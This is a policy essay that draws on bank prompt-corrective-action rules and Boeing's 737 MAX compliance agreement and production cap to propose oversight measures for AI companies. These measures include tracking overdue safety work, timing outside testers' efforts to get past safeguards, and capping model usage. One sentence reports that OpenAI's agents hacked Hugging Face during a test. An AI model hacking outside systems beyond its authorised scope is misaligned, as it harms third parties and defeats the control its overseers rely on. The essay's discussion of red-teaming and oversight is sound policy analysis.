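Automatic rules make it easier to refuse one more extension. Regulators told GAO that the law helped state officials close banks "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear". The rules are less reliable for very large companies. Some officials and an industry group thought large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or more time, and in 2008 the government used emergency powers to rescue some large banks.

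Early measures also produce more false alarms. GAO built a model from indicators such as bad loans, earnings and easily sold assets. In early 2008 it gave banks that later failed without triggering the law an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates were right, a regulator who acted on every bank with a 20% risk would restrict four survivors for each failure. That would be unacceptable for closures, but reasonable for a restoration plan and a pause in growth. It makes sense to attach mild, reversible limits to early measures and keep severe ones for later, when there is less doubt.

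Regulators raised the required capital ratios in 2013. GAO reported that, as of June 2015, they were still considering earlier triggers but had not added any. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposes a ratio based on assets that have stopped earning money. Depositors could also use the ratio to monitor their bank.

### A measure for AI safety commitments

AI companies have a weaker version of the thrifts' incentive. If a model caused more damage than the company is worth, the owners would lose only the company and others would bear the rest. A valuable company has a lot to lose, so the incentive is probably strongest for one that is running out of money or falling behind its rivals. A regulator should be most careful about giving such a company extra time, even if its managers are sincere.

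AI safety has no single number like capital, and some obvious candidates would move as late as capital did.

| Measure | When it moves | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | After something has gone wrong | Monitor less, or call incidents minor |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | When a model is nearly ready for release | Test with weak methods |
| Share of promised safety work past its original due date | Often months before a release | Set easy dates, or mark unfinished work as done |
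| Time that outside testers need to get past a safeguard | As soon as attack methods overtake the safeguard | Choose weak testers, or prepare for one known attack |

The third measure is the closest equivalent to a bank's bad loans. Repeated missed milestones are evidence about a company's intentions, but an automatic rule could use them without anyone having to judge those intentions. Suppose a company has 40 open safety tasks, with 4 overdue in January and 10 in April. A rule that applies once 25% are overdue could require a recovery plan and bar the company from releasing a more capable model until the regulator accepts the plan. A false alarm would delay the company by some weeks.

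That measure shows only whether the work is on schedule, so a regulator would need the fourth to learn whether the safeguards hold. If a skilled team needed 40 hours to get past a safeguard in January and 6 hours in July, the safeguard would have weakened in practice even if the company had changed nothing. The regulator should choose the testers, keep their budget steady and vary their methods, because companies can easily game a known metric.

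A self-reported version would fail as the thrifts' accounts did. A thrift that lent a developer the money to pay the thrift's own fee was creating the evidence of its own success. An AI company that writes its list of safety tasks, sets the dates and decides when each task is finished could do much the same. The companies furthest behind would have the most reason to report good figures, so the measure would be least reliable for them, where accuracy matters most. Such pressure can affect honest staff too, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests.

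Banks also report their own figures every quarter, but examiners visit and can look at individual loans. An AI regulator would need similar access to test records and security systems. It should also treat a missing figure as a bad one, or a company could avoid the limits by not measuring.

The regulator needs constraints too, because the Bank Board approved the misleading accounts. A law could fix the definitions in advance and prevent companies already below the limit from benefiting if those definitions are later loosened. It could also copy the test for restoration plans. If a company proposed to catch up on its safety work by first building a more capable model to do it, the regulator would have to ask whether the plan increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

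For an AI company, the equivalent of closing a bank would be withdrawing the model whose safeguards had failed, since closing the company would rarely be the right final step. Any decision to leave the model running would need a written reason and an expiry date.

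## Boeing's compliance agreement and production cap

American authorities have tried two ways of making Boeing carry out promised reforms. In 2021 the Justice Department put off prosecuting Boeing in return for better controls against fraud, and relied mostly on the company's own reports to judge whether they worked. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, limited how many 737 MAX jets Boeing could build each month until inspectors were satisfied with its factories.

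### The agreement of 2021

Two 737 MAX jets crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Their pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the FAA staff who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing estimated that simulator training would have cost $243.6 million.

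On 7 January 2021, the U.S. Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution for three years. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Boeing also promised a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". If Boeing kept its promises, the Department would seek dismissal of the charge six months after the term ended. The Department had sole discretion to decide whether Boeing had kept them.

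Boeing did its own testing of the programme. It had to send the Department a first report within a year and at least two more after that, the last due 30 days before the end of the term. The two sides also met at least quarterly. The reports were confidential, partly because the Department feared that publication would discourage cooperation. At the end, Boeing's chief executive and finance chief had to certify that the company had disclosed any evidence of fraud, but they did not have to certify that the programme worked.

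The Department decided against an independent monitor because the deception was not widespread and senior managers had not helped with it, because Boeing had already improved its controls, and because Boeing had agreed to report on itself. That decision makes sense if the problem was two dishonest pilots, but Boeing's record made it a poor candidate for reporting on itself. Its response had "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months, and in 2015 it had settled a civil case with the FAA over safety and quality.

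### The finding of breach

In January 2024, days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The plane had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. On 14 May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. They did not mention the panel in their two-page letter, according to MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024). Boeing said it believed it had "honored the terms", Quartz reported.

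Prosecutors gave their reasons in July, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024). They credited Boeing with "considerable steps", such as stronger compliance controls and training in how to deal openly with regulators. But they found that Boeing had not extended its fraud controls far enough into its factories. This mattered because Boeing has to certify to the FAA that each 737 MAX it delivers to an American customer is airworthy, and it relies on factory records to do so. Prosecutors described three weaknesses:

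- Workers often finished or corrected jobs out of sequence, which makes defects likelier. Boeing's own assessments identified this danger between 2021 and 2023, but senior executives put moving aircraft through the factory first.
- Staff removed parts without recording it, so Boeing could not verify that they had put the parts back properly. The FAA had taken numerous formal and informal actions over removals since 2019.
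- Workers stamped jobs as complete when they were not. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports about improper stamping and responded with training, but did not test well enough whether the training worked.

These are the prosecutors' views, which Boeing did not have to endorse, and no trial has tested them. Boeing had an arguable case, because parts of the agreement focus on its dealings with regulators and airlines. A manager could honestly have considered a missing removal record a quality problem rather than fraud. The prosecutors' interpretation is still better, because a false stamp in the factory can lead to a false certificate at the FAA.

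But the same officials had met Boeing every quarter and commented on its plans for each review. If they never asked about the factories, some of the blame is theirs. If they asked and Boeing did nothing, that would be much stronger evidence of bad faith. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the reports are confidential. They also can't tell whether prosecutors would have found a breach without the accident, which happened about a month after Boeing's last report was due.

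### How the case ended

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor. The government would have chosen the monitor from a pool of six candidates, from which Boeing could strike one, and Boeing could not have hired the monitor for three years afterwards. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, and one of his concerns was the deal's diversity policy, according to Fortune (2025). The two sides negotiated again, and by the following May the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) had replaced both the guilty plea and the monitor.

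| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Three years of probation | Two years |
| Who checks | Boeing | A monitor chosen by the government | Boeing and a consultant it hires |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None | $455 million | $455 million, counted from July 2024 |
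| What Boeing's leaders certify at the end | That it disclosed evidence of fraud | That it met its compliance obligations | Both |

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the victims' families that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog whose contributors include a lawyer for the families, quotes his scathing criticism of letting Boeing replace a monitor with "a consultant of its own choosing". But according to FlightGlobal, he concluded that he could not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors.

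The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their earlier challenge premature. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

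None of these rulings is evidence about whether Boeing has reformed, because the judges were deciding what courts may review. The required spending is also weak evidence. Boeing could count money it had spent in the ten months before it signed, and spending $455 million on staff and systems doesn't show that either works.

### Three questions about a compliance programme

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice. The table applies this test to Boeing during the 2021 agreement, using the prosecutors' findings.

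| Question | Evidence prosecutors look for | Boeing, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | An assessment of the company's own risks, clear policies, training, a confidential way to report misconduct, checks on business partners and on companies it buys | Policies and reporting channels existed, but the factory risk assessments did not treat out-of-sequence work as a fraud risk |
| Is it adequately resourced and applied in good faith? | Leaders' conduct, the compliance staff's independence, budget and access to data, and whether pay and discipline reward compliance | Boeing strengthened its compliance staff but left them out of those assessments, and executives put production first |
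| Does it work in practice? | Regular testing, proper investigations, and analysis of what caused past misconduct | Stamping problems persisted after the training, and some employees did not understand the rules |

On the first question, Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation "Hallmarks Summary"* explains that a compliance programme should be able to detect the misconduct most likely to occur in the company's line of business. For an aircraft manufacturer, that surely includes false build records. On a scale like the one used for Albuquerque's police, Boeing would have scored fairly well for policy, less well for training and badly for practice.

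The second question is the most useful for AI. The Department restates good faith as whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", which a regulator can check without having to judge anyone's intentions. An AI company could show its safety team's budget, the records the team can see and the last release the team delayed. If the team has never delayed a release, every model might have been ready, so the regulator should also ask what happened when the team objected.

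Boeing's answers don't prove that it was stalling. It did much of what it had promised, and in about April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamping at its South Carolina factory, although it was under intense scrutiny by then. Its executives' priorities count against it more, because for up to three years they did too little about their own staff's warnings of out-of-sequence work.

### The production cap

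After the panel blew out, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the MAX jets a month. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) calls the cap unprecedented. The FAA also gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan, which the company delivered in May 2024. The plan set six measures for the FAA to follow:

- the share of workers who were proficient at their jobs
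- hours spent fixing faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft left final assembly
- faults per aircraft found before delivery

The fifth measure is close to the out-of-sequence work that prosecutors complained about. It would also appear to improve if workers falsely stamped unfinished jobs as complete, so the figures are of little use unless somebody examines the aircraft. FAA inspectors monitored the 737 factory from early 2024, according to American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing's Production Rate*. In September 2025, the agency's head said it was moving as fast as it reasonably could.

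That month the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, after a review of production quality that the agency's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (2025) describes as thorough. Boeing and the FAA were to issue certificates in alternate weeks. The aircraft come from the same production lines, so comparing the two sets of inspections is useful. If FAA inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff report in theirs, Boeing is probably missing some.

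On 17 October 2025, twenty-one months after imposing the cap, the FAA raised it to 42. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that inspectors extensively reviewed the production lines before the increase. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing had spent months fixing quality problems, improving training and sorting out its parts supply to win the increase.

Boeing has since tested a rate of 47 aircraft per month (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*), which is above the October limit, presumably with the FAA's agreement. A shortage of wings then slowed its efforts to stabilize production at that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that Boeing had to complete another FAA audit before delivering any aircraft from its new 737 production line.

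### Did the cap give better evidence than the reports?

The production cap probably gave better evidence than the 2021 compliance agreement, mainly because someone outside Boeing inspected the aircraft and Boeing gained only if that person was satisfied. Under the agreement, Boeing wrote the reports itself and faced no consequence until the end of the term. The inspections would have helped less without the cap. The FAA had been taking action over removals for years before the accident, but Boeing could keep building aircraft at the same pace.

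A cap puts pressure on a company only when the company could otherwise exceed it. If Boeing can build *r* aircraft a month, the cap is *c*, and each extra aircraft is worth *m* in profit, the cap costs Boeing this much each month:

*m* × (*r* − *c*) if *r* is greater than *c*, and nothing otherwise

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept Boeing's 2024 output well below the cap of 38 planes a month. The cap therefore barely constrained Boeing that year, and staying under it was not evidence of the company's intentions. Compliance became a real test of those intentions in 2025, when Boeing wanted to build 42 planes a month.

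Raising production in small steps also helped. The increase from 38 to 42 planes a month was about 11%, small enough for inspectors to see whether faults rose before they allowed more. But good quality at 42 a month doesn't guarantee good quality at 52, which Boeing hopes to reach in 2027 according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Faster production puts more strain on workers and suppliers, as the trouble with wings suggests.

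It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cap, because Boeing was facing prosecution for much of the same period and needed to win back airlines and passengers. The FAA gave no scores on the six measures when it announced the increase to 42, so outsiders have to trust the judgement of an agency that knew Boeing badly needed the revenue. The Justice Department's later confidence in Boeing is weaker evidence than it seems, because prosecutors relied partly on the FAA's oversight when they dropped their demand for a monitor.

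### A limit on the use of an AI model

An AI regulator could limit how widely a company may offer a model until a promised safeguard passes an outside test. Suppose a company promises to detect customers who use its model for cyberattacks. The regulator could allow 10,000 business customers at first and, however good the company's written reports were, raise the limit to 100,000 only after the company had caught at least 90 of 100 attacks that outsiders staged without warning.

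A cap on an AI company's customers would protect the public less than Boeing's production cap did. Each aircraft carries its own risk, so building fewer endangers fewer people, but one stolen copy of an AI model could cause enormous harm however few customers the model had. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, so a cap on customers would have made no difference. The cap would also have to cover the company's internal use, for example by limiting the number of agents it may run with internet access.

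Inspectors also have far more aircraft to examine than AI models. Suppose a serious fault affects 2% of aircraft, and inspectors always notice it when they examine an affected one. If they examine all 38 aircraft built in a month, they have a 54% chance of finding the fault, and a 90% chance over three months. If a company releases four AI models a year and 2% of releases have some equally serious fault, inspectors have only an 8% chance of finding one in a year. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so the limit should start again at the lowest level with every major release.

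Enforcement would also be harder. Finished aircraft are easy to count, and each needs a certificate before it can fly, but American law requires no such certificate for an AI model. Without access to the servers, the regulator would depend on the company's usage records, and it could not limit a model that people had already downloaded.

A cap might be a stronger incentive for an AI company than for Boeing, because an AI company's customers can switch to a rival within days, while airlines often wait years for a new jet. But the cap would also give the company more reason to hide faults and lobby to have it lifted early. If customers switched to a rival with worse safeguards, the cap could increase the danger, so a regulator should set the same conditions for every company with a comparably capable model.
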